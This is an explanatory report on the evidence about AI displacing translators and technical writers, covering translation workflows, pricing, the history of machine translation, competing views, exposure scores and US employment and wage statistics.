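# How AI is affecting translators and technical writers: the evidence on displacement so far

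## Translation, technical writing and the AI tools used in them

Translation means putting a written text into another language. Technical writing means explaining a product or procedure to the people who use it, in documents such as manuals, help pages and reference guides. A company that sells a product abroad with a translated manual uses both. A large language model (LLM), the type of general text-generating program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can translate English into Portuguese and turn an engineer's notes into a draft help page. Machine translation (MT), software that translates without a person, has been free on the web since the late 1990s, but technical writers had little software that could draft for them until the end of 2022.

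Translators work in writing, while interpreters convert speech or sign language in courtrooms, hospitals and conference halls. Some people do both, and government statisticians count the two occupations together. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*, they held about 73,900 jobs in 2025. The bureau expects demand for sign language interpreters to grow as video calling spreads, so the combined total could barely change even if translation work declined.

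The same occupation includes localisers, who adapt a product, its text and its conventions to another market so that it seems to have originated there. Advertising goes further with transcreation, which means rewriting a text for another culture, where the effect matters more than the wording.

### One translation order

An American pump maker that needs a 10,000-word manual in Spanish could hire a translator directly, but companies with regular work tend to use an agency, which passes the order to a translator, usually a freelancer. ISO's *Translation services* (2015), the international standard for such work, sets out the stages of the work.

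The agency first checks that it can do the job, sends a quotation and signs an agreement. A project manager then prepares the order. Much depends on what the client supplies, and the American Translators Association's *Guide to Buying Translation Services, Part II* advises buyers to settle early who will read the text, what language those readers speak and where they live, since Spanish differs somewhat between Madrid and Mexico City. The project manager then picks a translator. The standard requires the translator to have a translation degree, another degree plus two years of full-time experience, or five years of full-time experience. The agency remains responsible for any work it subcontracts.

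The translator opens the manual in a program that splits it into segments, usually sentences, and looks up each one in a translation memory, a database of previously translated sentences. If last year's manual had "Remove the four screws" and this year's has "Remove the six screws", the program offers the old Spanish translation for the translator to correct. Translators call this a fuzzy match.

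Many segments have no match in the translation memory, and some of these take research to translate. In *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*, a 2023 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, the legal translator Barbara Leon explains that Spanish has 20 or 30 possible renderings of the legal term "trust", and that choosing one takes knowledge of both legal systems and of the document. Marc Eybert-Guillon, who localises video games, often gets a single word to translate without context. He may play an unreleased version of the game or ask the developers to find out what the word refers to.

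The translator then checks the finished text and sends it back. A second person, the reviser, compares the Spanish with the English line by line. According to Tomedes' *What is ISO 17100*, a guide from a translation vendor, the client cannot waive this step. Two optional steps may follow, a review in which a pump specialist reads only the Spanish and a proofread before printing. The project manager confirms that the text meets the client's specifications and releases it. The new sentence pairs then go into the memory. The agency usually gives the memory to the client too, as Yamada (2026) points out in *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI*, and few translators claim a right to it.

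### Raw machine translation and post-editing

Machine translation can be used in this chain in two ways. Raw machine translation goes to the reader unchecked, so every paid step after the project manager's disappears. In post-editing, often abbreviated to MTPE in job offers, a person is paid to correct the machine's version. ISO left post-editing out of its 2015 standard but later gave it a separate one (ISO, 2017), which defines two levels. Full post-editing aims for a text comparable to a human translation, and light post-editing only for one the reader can understand. Either way, the post-editor works with three texts (the original, the machine's version and the corrected one), while a translator works with two.

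The boundary of post-editing is less firm than the definitions suggest. A note in the 2015 standard said that a translator who sees a machine suggestion on screen and decides whether to use it is not post-editing, but ISO dropped that note two years later. Two people doing the same work in the same software could therefore give different answers to a survey that asks whether they post-edit, so percentages for the share of work that is post-editing need some caution.

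### One help page

When a software company adds a feature, such as a way to schedule reports, somebody has to tell customers how to use it. *How I Write Docs as an Engineer* lists the material that typically exists by then: the online discussion where the idea began, an internal specification, and the code changes, which come with a paragraph or two of description and perhaps an example.

None of this material is written for customers, so a technical writer reads the specification, interviews the engineers and testers, gets access to a test version and goes through the steps as a user would. *How I Write*, one writer's account of the job, gives roughly this order. The interviews fill gaps in the notes about who needs the feature, what goes wrong and what the engineers thought too obvious to write down. The writer then makes an outline, which also settles where the new text belongs in the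 existing documentation, and writes a draft for colleagues to review.

Testing instructions takes up more of a technical writer's job than outsiders might expect. Johnson (2019), in *The essence of technical writing, and my five stages of review*, describes documenting a product for Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. He had to repair a faulty television app and change its configuration before he could see his instructions work from start to finish. He considers this testing the most important of his five reviews. The other four are by the product team, field engineers and support staff, lawyers, and partners with early access to the product. He finds that engineers catch inaccuracies but are "terrible at identifying assumptions". The work continues after publication because the product changes, and engineers do not always tell the writer.

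GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, divides the labour differently. According to its *Workflows*, the product manager decides what a page must cover and the developer who built the feature writes the first version. The technical writer advises, reviews, and looks after the wording of buttons and error messages. If fewer than three days remain before a release, the company can publish the page first and have the writer review it later. GitLab also requires a technical writer to review any AI-generated documentation, and it holds the person who submitted the text responsible for its accuracy.

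The work an LLM would replace depends on who writes the first draft. Where technical writers do, an LLM that drafts takes over part of their work. At a company organised like GitLab, where developers draft, it mainly saves developers time, and the writers may end up with more pages to review.

### How translators and technical writers earn their money

In the United States, freelance translators have traditionally charged by the word and interpreters by the hour or day, according to The ATA Chronicle's *An Hourly Fee for Translation?* (2016). The American Translators Association's *How Much Does a Translation Cost?* also lists a price per character for languages written in characters, a flat fee for a birth certificate, an hourly rate for marketing copy, a minimum charge for very small jobs and a surcharge for rush jobs. Subtitlers commonly charge per minute of video. In *Translation & Interpretation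 Budgeting Standards for Projects and Programs* (2022), University of Wisconsin–Madison Extension told its staff to budget $0.13 to $0.35 per translated word, which would put the Spanish pump manual between $1,300 and $3,500. This is what the buyer pays, and if an agency is involved, it keeps part of that amount.

In a comment on the association's article, one reader objected that per-word pricing is the default only "in the low-end bulk market" and encourages clients to haggle over pennies.

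The unit matters because it lets an agency price the software's contribution sentence by sentence. Yamada describes how agencies pay a reduced rate for any sentence that resembles one stored in the translation memory. If 4,000 of the manual's 10,000 words fall in such sentences and the agency pays half the usual rate for them, the translator's fee drops by a fifth, though the work may not drop by the same amount. Machine translation extends this reasoning to the entire text because it provides a draft of every sentence.

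Most technical writers are salaried. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Writers* reports that most are employees of the companies that use their work, generally full time, and that some freelance for a fee per assignment. The median pay for technical writers was $90,390 in May 2025, against $60,170 for interpreters and translators. An employer cannot easily reduce a salary according to how much text a machine has drafted, so if software makes salaried writers faster, the saving is more likely to come from employing fewer of them.

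### A short history of the tools

Translation memory came into use before professionals took machine translation seriously. Yamada recounts that by 2000 people in the trade were disputing whether a memory belonged to the client, the agency or the translator.

Oxford professor Carl Benedikt Frey traces machine translation to a 1954 experiment on an IBM 701 computer. The ALPAC report of 1966 doubted that the technology was feasible, and research funding in the United States dried up. Babel Fish put a free translator on the web in 1997. Google offered one from 2001, using a commercial system whose quality it later admitted was not very good.

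Most commercial systems of that period were rule-based, using vocabularies and grammars that linguists defined by hand. On 28 April 2006, *Statistical machine translation live* (Och, 2006) announced Google's replacement, which learned from billions of words of text, including human translations paired with their originals. According to Google's *Breaking down the language barrier* (2012), an early version took 40 hours on 1,000 machines to translate 1,000 sentences, but after a year's work the system took less than a second per sentence. The first Android app followed in January 2010 (Google, 2011), and Frey credits the phone app and its link with the Chrome browser for much of the system's later spread. In the 2012 announcement, Google estimated that its system translated in about a day what all the world's professional translators produced in a year, but said that "nothing beats a human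 translator" for nuanced or critical work.

Neural machine translation came into wide use in 2016. A neural network learns the whole task from pairs of sentences, rather than assembling a translation from statistically likely phrases. A mechanism called attention lets it learn how much weight to give each part of the original as it produces each word. In 2017 researchers at Google built the Transformer, a network based on attention alone, and tested it on English–German and English–French translation. LLMs now use that design, so the AI tools that technical writers use came partly from translation research.

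OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. An LLM of this kind learns mainly from ordinary text, supplemented by paired translations, and can do much more than translate. A user can ask for a Spanish version, then a shorter one, then a friendlier one, or can ask for an entirely new manual. The ability to draft new text was the main change for technical writers, whose earlier tools mostly checked text that a person had written. GitLab's writers, for example, use a program called Vale to find breaches of house style.

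The two lines have since merged. Google Translate uses the company's Gemini model to suggest alternative phrasings and explain when each one fits (Sheets, 2026, *Get more context and understand translations more deeply*). It serves about a billion people in some 250 languages (Yao, 2026, *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*). Today's models translate whole documents in one go and draft help pages from a specification and the code. Nearly every language company in Britain now uses AI in some form, according to the trade body ATC (2026), though how much they use it varies widely.

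### How work can disappear, and where it would show

Displacement is a fall in paid human work because a machine does it. Exposure is an estimate of how many of a job's tasks AI could do, and does not measure whether anyone has lost work. Translators also complain of lower rates and of being moved from translating to checking, but these are not displacement, because the translators still have the work. The move to checking may be deskilling, meaning that the remaining work needs less skill, or that clients treat it and pay for it as if it did.

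| What happens | Where it shows | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| An employer lays off staff | Company announcements, press reports, job counts | Surveys of freelancers |
| Someone leaves and the employer hires nobody | Job counts over several years, job advertisements | Layoff reports |
| An agency or client sends a freelancer fewer orders | Surveys of freelancers, postings on freelance websites | Layoff reports; job counts, unless the freelancer gives up |
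| An agency pays less per word | Rate surveys, invoices | Job counts, employers' payroll data |
| Translation turns into checking | Surveys of daily tasks, agencies' order books | Job counts |

Some jobs are also never created, as when a company uses free software instead of hiring its first translator. Researchers can only estimate such losses by comparing actual employment with what they would have expected without the technology, as Frey and his co-author did for American cities. The result depends on how good the comparison is.

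Freelance losses are the hardest to find in official figures. Freelancers have no job for an employer to cut, and one whose orders fall by half is still counted as a self-employed translator. Workloads in the occupation are normally uneven, so a few slow months may not look unusual. The survey behind the wage figures leaves out the self-employed, though its figures can show that pay and the number of workers move separately. Understanding AI notes that between 2010 and 2021 the number of American interpreters and translators rose while their median pay fell after inflation. A translator in Spain who loses an American agency's orders does not appear in American figures at all.

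The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that 28% of interpreters and translators are self-employed. The share is probably higher among translators alone, since hospitals and schools employ many of the interpreters. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025. Of those who described their employment, 53% were independent, 37% worked for agencies and 9% were in-house at other organisations. Bowker and Rodrigues add that companies with both staff and outside translators may cut the outside work first. If so, the first losses would fall on the people whom official data cover worst.

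Surveys like theirs are the obvious remedy, but they have gaps too. Only 175 of the association's roughly 2,750 members completed the questionnaire, and nearly half of those who gave their experience had been in the trade for 21 years or more. Translators who had quit and let their membership lapse would not have received it.

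## Four views of what AI is doing to these jobs

Official figures would miss much of the loss, so informed people can disagree about what has happened. Most take one or more of four positions. Some think machines are displacing people and will displace more. Others think people keep their work but are paid less to check what machines produce. Some think AI helps people without replacing them, and some think employers blame AI for cuts they make for other reasons. Several of the people below hold more than one of these views.

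### Displacement is under way and will grow

Frey told CNN in January 2026 that mass displacement had not happened but was very likely to follow. He and Pedro Llanos-Paredes reported in VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025) that translator employment declined in the parts of the United States where people used Google Translate more, even though it was for years much worse than a professional translator. The case for his forecast is that if weak software reduced translators' work, better software at the same price should reduce it more.

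AI can displace workers without mass job losses because companies mostly stop placing orders and seldom dismiss anyone. John Burn-Murdoch, who writes a newsletter on AI and work with Sarah O'Connor, makes this point in the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, from June 2026. He writes that inferior tools may not replace specialists overnight, but they often start reducing demand for new work. Translators with regular clients could then notice little for years, while newcomers found no clients.

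On this view, post-editing jobs are not safe either. O'Connor understands that more companies are starting to drop the human check because they are increasingly satisfied with machine output. The argument depends only on buyers accepting a machine's version once it is good enough for their purpose, even if a person would do better, and on machine output being good enough for a growing range of texts.

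Translators' associations share the fear, though they think far less of the machines. CEATL (2024), the European federation of literary translators' associations, calls them "traductoides", or translatoids, and says they produce textual material but cannot translate. It argues that machines make translations more alike, partly because people tend to accept the first option offered. It also rejects the idea that some books suit machines better than others. A publisher who accepted that idea could hand whole genres over to machines, leaving less work for translators.

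Spain's audiovisual translators' association, ATRAE, has been campaigning since 2021, when it urged the major streaming platforms to stop using post-editing. The series *Squid Game* prompted that protest, according to *ATRAE States its View on Post-Editing*, which IAPTI, an international translators' association, published in English to support ATRAE. ATRAE's current campaign, *Traducción humana*, offers a manifesto to sign and videos, including one on how to keep post-editing from taking over the sector. Poor quality may protect these jobs less than one would expect, since viewers who dislike the subtitles cannot order better ones.

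The argument is weakest where it extrapolates from the past to the future. Buyers probably gave Google Translate the texts where errors mattered least, so the texts they still send to human translators may be harder to automate. Frey's forecast holds only if the models become good at those texts too, or if buyers care less about errors than translators suppose.

### People keep working, but as cheaper checkers

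O'Connor interviewed translators for a book on work and technology and concluded that things were going badly for them. Many agencies had replaced translation from scratch with post-editing. Because they expected post-editing to take much less time, they cut the rate, by half or more in the cases she describes.

The translators told O'Connor that checking properly is harder than translating, because they have to read the original and the machine's version together. Mark Rawson, who works between English and Chinese in Taiwan, called it "two or three times harder than pure translation work". If he is right, post-editors have to either accept much lower hourly earnings or rush and let their standards slip. Many experienced translators refuse the work, and O'Connor reports that people with less skill and experience are taking their place.

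This harder work still counts as deskilled because agencies pay for it as if it were easier. An agency that pays by the word pays the same for a thorough check as for a quick one, and the client often cannot read the translation. AVTE (2024), a European federation of audiovisual translators, goes further, calling post-editing "more of a hindrance than a help" and saying it nearly always leads to worse results. By that account, post-editing does not save the time that is supposed to justify the lower rate.

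Burn-Murdoch explains the damage by comparing translators with software developers. When AI does the laborious work of typing out code, experienced developers have more time for solving problems. In translation, AI takes over the problem-solving, which is deciding how to carry a meaning into another language. He writes that this leaves "a much more routine, fragmented and less specialised husk of a job".

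Economists have a general version of this argument. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), distinguishes two ways a technology can take over part of a job. If the technology handles the tasks that need less expertise and expands demand for specialists, their wages can rise. If it makes expert skills accessible to more people, wages can fall while more people do the job. An increase in the number of translators would therefore not refute O'Connor and Burn-Murdoch, and might even result from what they describe.

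They do not claim that employment is safe, either. Burn-Murdoch reads the American figures as showing that demand for translators is falling along with their pay, so he sees deskilling as well as displacement. The essayist Kenneth Kronenberg also links the two. His *Are Translators Necessary?* (2025) treats literary translation as a test of whether we want a society in which people are "increasingly pushed aside, de-skilled, and demoralized".

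### AI assists and does not replace

The hopeful view predates ChatGPT. In *Not lost in translation*, a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, Borgonovi, Hervé and Seitz (2023) examined where machine translation might complement language professionals and where it might replace them. They used online job vacancies from ten countries between 2015 and 2019 to track demand for these professionals and the skills employers wanted. They saw benefits in easier communication between languages, but also dangers in machine output that was still often inaccurate. Their data end three years before ChatGPT's release, and vacancies cover little of the freelance market.

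Greg Rosalsky of NPR's Planet Money made the case more fully in June 2024, in Michigan Public's *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs*. He pointed out that the number of American interpreters and translators grew by 49.4% between 2008 and 2018 and, on a different measure, from the Census Bureau, by 11% between 2020 and 2023. At the time, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected growth of about 4% over the following decade. All of these figures include interpreters, and some of the growth after 2020 may be recovery from the pandemic.

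Rosalsky's interviewees gave several reasons why human translators still had work. Two representatives of the American Translators Association, Bridget Hylak and Daniel Sebesta, mentioned the serious consequences of errors in legal and medical texts, the poor results in languages with little training data, and American civil rights law, which requires courts and schools to provide language services. Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning app Duolingo, said that people still translated every button in the app because the company could not risk a mistake there. He said machines had made translation faster and cheaper, and as a result "there's a lot more demand".

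The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu agreed that the jobs would survive for some time, but he thought most translators would earn less as the supply of translation grew, except perhaps for an elite such as book translators and diplomatic interpreters. Sebesta instead expected a growing gap, with higher incomes for translators who master AI and lower ones for those who do not. Acemoglu also thought the technology was "not that reliable", a judgement on the models of early 2024 that is now the most dated part of the report.

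People who hold this view today make much the same case. The American Translators Association's *When AI Doesn’t Replace Jobs* (2025) bases its argument on the film *Watch the Skies*, which used visual dubbing to alter the picture so that the actors' lips match the new dialogue. Olga Beregovaya of the translation company Smartling contends that AI does most of the work and a person does the rest. She adds, in Chain of Thought's *Does AI replace human translators?* (2026), that output in less common languages still reads fluently when it is wrong, because the errors are in facts and culture, not grammar. If she is right, clients who do not know the language cannot spot these errors and have good reason to pay someone who does.

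Public bodies that use translators, and some professional associations, also consider people indispensable. A Finnish journal article, *Mihin kääntäjiä ja tulkkeja enää tarvitaan tekoälyn aikakaudella?* ("What are translators and interpreters still needed for in the age of AI?"), collects 14 answers from, among others, the police language services, the defence forces' language centre, the European Commission's translation department and associations of lawyers and writers. They worry about citizens' rights, data security and emergencies in which a mistake could kill someone. In China, Peng Tianyang, who heads a graduate school of translation in Beijing, says that no reputable publisher prints a machine's draft unedited. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026) reports his figures for the Chinese trade: about 6.9 million people, growing by 0.9% a year, with 99.1% of professional translators now working with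 machines.

Most of these people teach, sell or practise translation, so they have an interest in the conclusion but also know the work first-hand. They make two claims that need separate support. One is that some texts will always go to a person, which would preserve the profession at some size. The other is that cheaper translation raises demand enough to keep the same number of people busy. If software cuts the human time per word by 40%, clients must order two-thirds more words from people to keep total hours the same (1 ÷ 0.6 is about 1.67). If it cuts the time by 75%, they must order four times as many words as before. Text that clients publish as raw machine translation adds nothing to those hours.

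In *The Emerging Picture of a Changed Profession*, Johnson (2026) describes the new technical writer as a cyborg, a person working in constant conversation with a machine. He argues that nobody around him has managed to automate even one complex process from start to finish, and that a technical writer's job contains many of them.

He tried it himself with release notes, the short announcements of what has changed in a new version of a product. He writes more than 100 of them a year. His script collects the differences between the old and new files, and an LLM summarises them. The notes go wrong when an engineer labels a feature "launched", then decides to keep it in preview and changes the label back. They miss the reversal and list the feature as launched. Johnson says that small problems like this turn up in nearly every release, and that an error near the start corrupts everything after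 it unless a person catches it.

His own job has still changed a great deal. He interviews engineers less, because he learns more from the code than he did from their brief notes. He writes little himself, and mostly tells the AI what he wants and then corrects it. He says that people "aren't being replaced (at least not yet)", a more careful claim than the word "augmented" in his title suggests. He also urges students to become "the 3x tech writer", who gets three times as much done with AI. An employer with such writers will need fewer of them unless it needs three times as much documentation. Johnson's failed release notes show why the last writer is hard to remove, but they are little evidence of how many writers a company will keep.

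### Employers blame AI for cuts with other causes

Some economists and journalists are less doubtful of the job losses than of the claim that AI caused them. Employers cited AI in 112,713 American job cuts announced from January to July 2026, about 24% of the total, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. But the firm counts the reasons employers give and does not check them, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data company Lightcast, said of the idea that AI is replacing workers en masse that "we are not seeing that in the labor data".

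Sceptics argue that companies have their own reasons to blame AI for layoffs. O'Brien (2025), in *Laying off workers because of AI is more of a fashionable excuse*, describes technology companies that mention AI in their layoff notices partly to show investors that they are becoming more efficient. This sounds better than admitting they hired too many people. ChatGPT appeared just as the pandemic hiring boom ended, so a fall in jobs after 2022 has at least two possible explanations. The jobs site Indeed found in July 2025 that technology vacancies were 36% below their early 2020 level, but its economist Brendon Bernard said they had moved much like vacancies in work with little exposure to AI.

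Another view is that AI may not have saved enough work to explain the job cuts, in which case employers must be cutting for some other reason or in the hope of later savings. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports that some of these executives are cutting jobs anyway. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026) puts the cuts linked to AI since May 2023 at more than 180,000 and calls the evidence patchy.

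AI can lead to layoffs even when it hasn't taken over anyone's work. O'Brien found that companies cut staff to pay for AI more often than they cut staff because AI had replaced them. The software company Autodesk, for example, gave the need to invest in AI as one reason for cutting 1,350 people. A technical writer laid off to fund AI has lost the job because of AI in one sense, but this is not displacement, because AI has not taken over the writing.

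Some of the argument's limits appear in its own sources. Bernard found that entry-level workers had fared worst in technology hiring, and that the steepest declines were in areas such as marketing and administration, where the tasks overlap with what AI does well. National data also offer little reassurance about small occupations. Interpreters and translators hold fewer than one in 2,000 American jobs, so most of them could lose their work without visibly changing the total. Employers can also have reasons to play down AI's role. Duolingo became a symbol of AI replacing people after it let go of about a tenth of its contractors, including translators, and von Ahn insisted that AI was only part of the reason.

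The argument also fits salaried technical writers better than freelance translators. Technical writers lose their jobs in the same rounds of cuts as their colleagues, while freelancers get no announcement whose truth could be disputed.

### Why exposure scores settle nothing

People on different sides cite exposure scores, which place translators near the top. The best-known recent set comes from *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study. The researchers used an LLM to match each of 200,000 American conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot, from January to September 2024, to a list of 332 work activities, such as explaining technical details. An official database records which activities each occupation involves and how important they are.

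An activity counts if it makes up at least 0.05% of the chatbot's use. For each activity that passes, the researchers multiply three numbers:

completion rate × share of conversations where the AI could handle at least a moderate part of the activity × weight of the activity in the occupation

The researchers score each occupation by adding up the results for its activities. Suppose an activity makes up 30% of a job, the chatbot completes the task in 90% of the conversations, and it can handle at least a moderate part in half of them. The activity then adds 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.135, to the score. The researchers calculate one score for what users wanted and another for what the chatbot did, then average the two.

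Media and communication workers, the official group that includes translators and technical writers, scored 0.38, the highest of any group. Construction trades scored 0.07. The scores depend heavily on where the researchers set the 0.05% threshold, so 0.38 does not mean that AI can do 38% of the work. The researchers recommend using the scores to compare occupations and not reading much into the absolute numbers.

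Even the ranking does not measure lost work. The conversations came from the general public, so a tourist who asks Copilot to translate a menu can raise the translators' score, even though the tourist would never have hired a translator. Scores of this kind also leave out the cost of adopting the software, who is liable for errors, and whether the law requires a person. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues write that such scores measure whether automation is feasible and ignore most of what determines how likely and how fast it is.

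Employment in a partly automated job can rise if businesses reorganise around the technology. Cash machines took over a core task of bank tellers, but the number of tellers rose because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Tomlinson and colleagues give this example themselves, and call it "a mistake" to conclude from their scores that an occupation will lose jobs or pay. Their data date from 2024, and they note that models have improved dramatically since.

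Other scores have the same weakness. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated the share of an occupation's tasks on which an LLM would save at least half the time. Their scores have a correlation of 0.73 with Microsoft's, but both measure which jobs overlap with AI, not which have shrunk. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study comparing exposure with working conditions, uses a version of Eloundou's scores based on GPT-4's ratings and warns that it "is not a record of workers completing tasks with AI". Some researchers add data on actual use, but the result is not independent evidence of adoption if the formula still includes the theoretical estimate.

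A high score therefore fits all four views. Translators with one may be losing work to AI, checking its output, doing more work with its help, or facing cuts for which AI is only a plausible excuse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has begun using Microsoft's scores in its own exposure categories.

### The facts on which the views part

Employment is the most obvious test of these views, but it can distinguish only some of them. Frey's forecast implies that there will be far fewer translators than there would have been without the software. The American Translators Association's argument implies that employment will stay steady. O'Connor and Burn-Murdoch could be right about deskilling whether or not employment falls.

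For freelancers, the number of jobs that clients offer is a more direct measure. If AI is displacing them, that number should fall soon after better software appears, and fall more for translation than for work that machines do badly. A similar fall across all kinds of work would suggest a weak economy.

The deskilling view and the hopeful one differ on what should happen to translators' hourly earnings. A lower rate per word doesn't hurt translators if post-editing is enough faster to make up for it. If Rawson is right about the effort involved, their hourly earnings should have fallen sharply.

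The hopeful view also depends on the market for human work growing, since it assumes that cheaper translation will bring in new orders. Total industry revenue is a poor measure of that market because part of it now goes to software. The total can also be incomplete. Peng acknowledges that the Chinese industry's output shrank in 2025 but says the official count leaves out the technology companies that have moved into translation.

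The disagreement about quality is partly about whose judgement counts. Professionals compare a machine translation with what a good translator would have written, while buyers compare it with what they need and can afford. Buyers could therefore give most of the work to machines even if translators judge the results to be worse than a good translator's.

Identifying the cause calls for comparisons like Frey's between American cities, or between languages or kinds of work that AI reached at different times or to different degrees. Such comparisons are hard to find for technical writers, whose employers went through a hiring boom, a slump and the arrival of ChatGPT within about three years.

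## Translator employment: official figures and the Google Translate study

Detailed figures on translators' jobs are easiest to find for the United States, where the Bureau of Labor Statistics has counted translators and interpreters together for more than twenty years. The count published with its ten-year forecasts includes the self-employed, while the count from its survey of employers covers only employees.

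### The 2016 forecast and what happened

Interpreters and translators held 68,200 jobs in 2016, and the bureau expected that number to grow 18% to 80,300 by 2026, according to Slator, a news site for the language industry. The forecast for all occupations was 7%. Splinter's *Why translation is the fastest-growing career in the country* reported an earlier forecast of 46% growth for the decade to 2022, when only jobs for home health aides were expected to grow faster.

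As late as 2023, the occupation appeared on track to meet the 2016 forecast of 80,300 jobs by 2026. Slator reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 78,300 jobs that year, slightly more than steady growth toward the forecast would have produced. The bureau's count fell to 75,300 for 2024, and the latest edition of its occupational handbook gives 73,900 for 2025. Meeting the forecast would require a gain of 6,400 jobs in a single year, more than the occupation gained in the previous nine years combined.

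| Starting year | Jobs in that year | Forecast for ten years later | Forecast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 68,200 | 80,300 | 18% |
| 2023 | 78,300 | 80,100 | 2% |
| 2024 | 75,300 | 76,600 | 2% |
| 2025 | 73,900 | 75,400 | 2% |

The bureau forecast slow job growth from 2023 and again from 2024, but both times the next count was lower. Its latest forecast puts the number of jobs in 2035 below the 2023 level.

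The 2% growth forecast does not show that AI will do translators little harm, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will change work at the pace it has in the past, and warns that its methods are "not designed to account for rapid change". It also assumes full employment in the final year, so that a recession does not distort the long-term forecast. In the same article, the bureau writes that better AI translation has made interpreters and translators more productive and is reducing demand for them. It still forecasts growth because it expects other factors to increase demand, and several of these, such as a more diverse population and video calls in sign language, mean more work for interpreters.

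Growth accounts for only 150 of the about 6,000 openings forecast each year. The rest come from replacing people who retire or change occupation. Two editions earlier, the bureau expected 7,500 openings a year.

The growth that Greg Rosalsky cited in Michigan Public in June 2024 was real, but his two periods ended in 2018, a year before staff numbers peaked, and in 2023, the year with the highest of the four totals in the table. Without later figures, the occupation appeared to have withstood machine translation for fifteen years.

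Small changes between editions deserve little weight, because each total is the starting point of a separate forecast, and new survey data or methods can move it even if employment doesn't change. The forecasts can change too. CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for* page on the occupation, which copies the bureau's text, gives 17% growth from the same 2016 figure, with 11,400 new jobs where Slator's numbers imply 12,100. The fall of 4,400 jobs between 2023 and 2025 is large enough to take seriously, though the bureau has only two years of data on it so far.

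### Staff numbers fell before ChatGPT

The survey of employers goes back further. The early figures below come from the bureau's archived tables, *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and the later editions for *May 2007* and *May 2011*. The later figures come from *Interpreters and Translators Salary* on WageDex, a site that republishes the bureau's data.

| Year | Interpreters and translators on staff |
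|---|---|
| 2002 | 18,600 |
| 2007 | 33,680 |
| 2011 | 47,950 |
| 2015 | 49,650 |
| 2019 | 58,870 |
| 2021 | 52,170 |
| 2023 | 51,560 |
| 2025 | 52,060 |

In the Financial Times, John Burn-Murdoch writes that growth in translator employment nearly stopped around 2010 as Google Translate became popular. The table also shows this slowdown, with employers adding more than 14,000 interpreters and translators between 2007 and 2011 but only 1,700 in the next four years. Burn-Murdoch also finds that the occupation's share of all American employment is now almost 20% below its peak.

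A rough check gives a similar result. The Department of Labor's *May 2019 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* lists 58,870 interpreters and translators among 146.9 million employees, or about 40 in every 100,000. WageDex's *Average Salary in the U.S* lists 52,060 among 155.5 million in 2025, or about 33 in every 100,000. Their share of employment therefore fell by 16.5%. Roughly two-thirds of that fall came from a drop in the number of interpreters and translators, and the rest from growth in other jobs. Burn-Murdoch may have used a different series or peak, but the decline is substantial either way.

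The timing fits his explanation less well. He sees one turning point when Google Translate arrived and another now, with LLMs. Staff numbers fell by 6,810 between May 2019 and May 2025, but 6,700 of those jobs had gone by May 2021, eighteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since May 2021 the number has stayed between 51,560 and 53,360. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a standard error of 2.7% for the 2023 figure, so sampling alone could move it by about 2,700 in either direction. Staff employment therefore did not detectably fall in the period when LLMs became good at translation.

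The pandemic is a likely cause of the earlier drop. Schools employed 10,270 of the 51,560 interpreters and translators on staff in 2023, general hospitals 4,520 and local government 2,030. Many of them interpret for parents, patients and residents, and much of that work stopped or moved to video in 2020. Better machine translation may have contributed, but it does not seem to have been the main cause, since employers had 19% more interpreters and translators in 2019 than in 2015, even though neural machine translation had spread in between.

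### The fall since 2023 is among the self-employed

Each edition of the forecast also gives the share of interpreters and translators who are self-employed, which was 22% in 2016, 32% in 2023 and 28% in 2025. That is about 15,000 people in 2016, 25,000 in 2023 and 20,700 in 2025. Subtracting them from the totals leaves about 53,200 employees in each of the three years. On these figures, the whole rise between 2016 and 2023 and the whole fall since then took place among the self-employed.

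A fall of around 17% in two years, with staff numbers steady, is consistent with clients sending less work to freelancers while keeping their own employees. It also fits Bowker and Rodrigues's suggestion that outside work may decline first.

It is not strong evidence, though. The bureau estimates the number of self-employed translators from a household survey that includes few of them, and it rounds the shares to whole percentages. Because of rounding alone, the fall could be anywhere from 3,600 to 5,100. Some of the missing freelancers may have retired or moved to other occupations. Self-employment had grown by two-thirds before 2023, during the years when machine translation improved most, perhaps partly because people who lost staff jobs after 2019 went freelance. These figures would show growth whether more freelancers were sharing the same amount of work or demand had really increased.

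Every figure so far combines interpreters with translators. If 60% of the people counted were interpreters, and their number rose by 10% while the number of translators fell by 20%, the total would fall by only 2% (0.6 × 1.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.98). Nobody knows the actual split, so a small fall in the total is compatible with a large fall among translators, or with none if interpreters lost the jobs.

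### Why two accounts of pay disagree

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports a median wage of $60,170 for interpreters and translators in May 2025, 18% above the $50,980 median for all workers. The Financial Times reports that translators' typical pay has settled below the economy-wide average for the first time. Both reports are correct because they use different averages.

Half of workers earn less than the median wage and half earn more. The mean is total pay divided by the number of workers, so a few very high salaries can raise it a lot. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives a national mean of $69,770, 37% above the national median. Translation has few very high salaries. Its best-paid tenth starts at $103,660, and its mean, $66,360, is only 10% above its median. The median for interpreters and translators is therefore higher than the national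 median, while their mean is about 5% below the national mean. The newspaper's claim holds only for means, although "typical" normally suggests a median.

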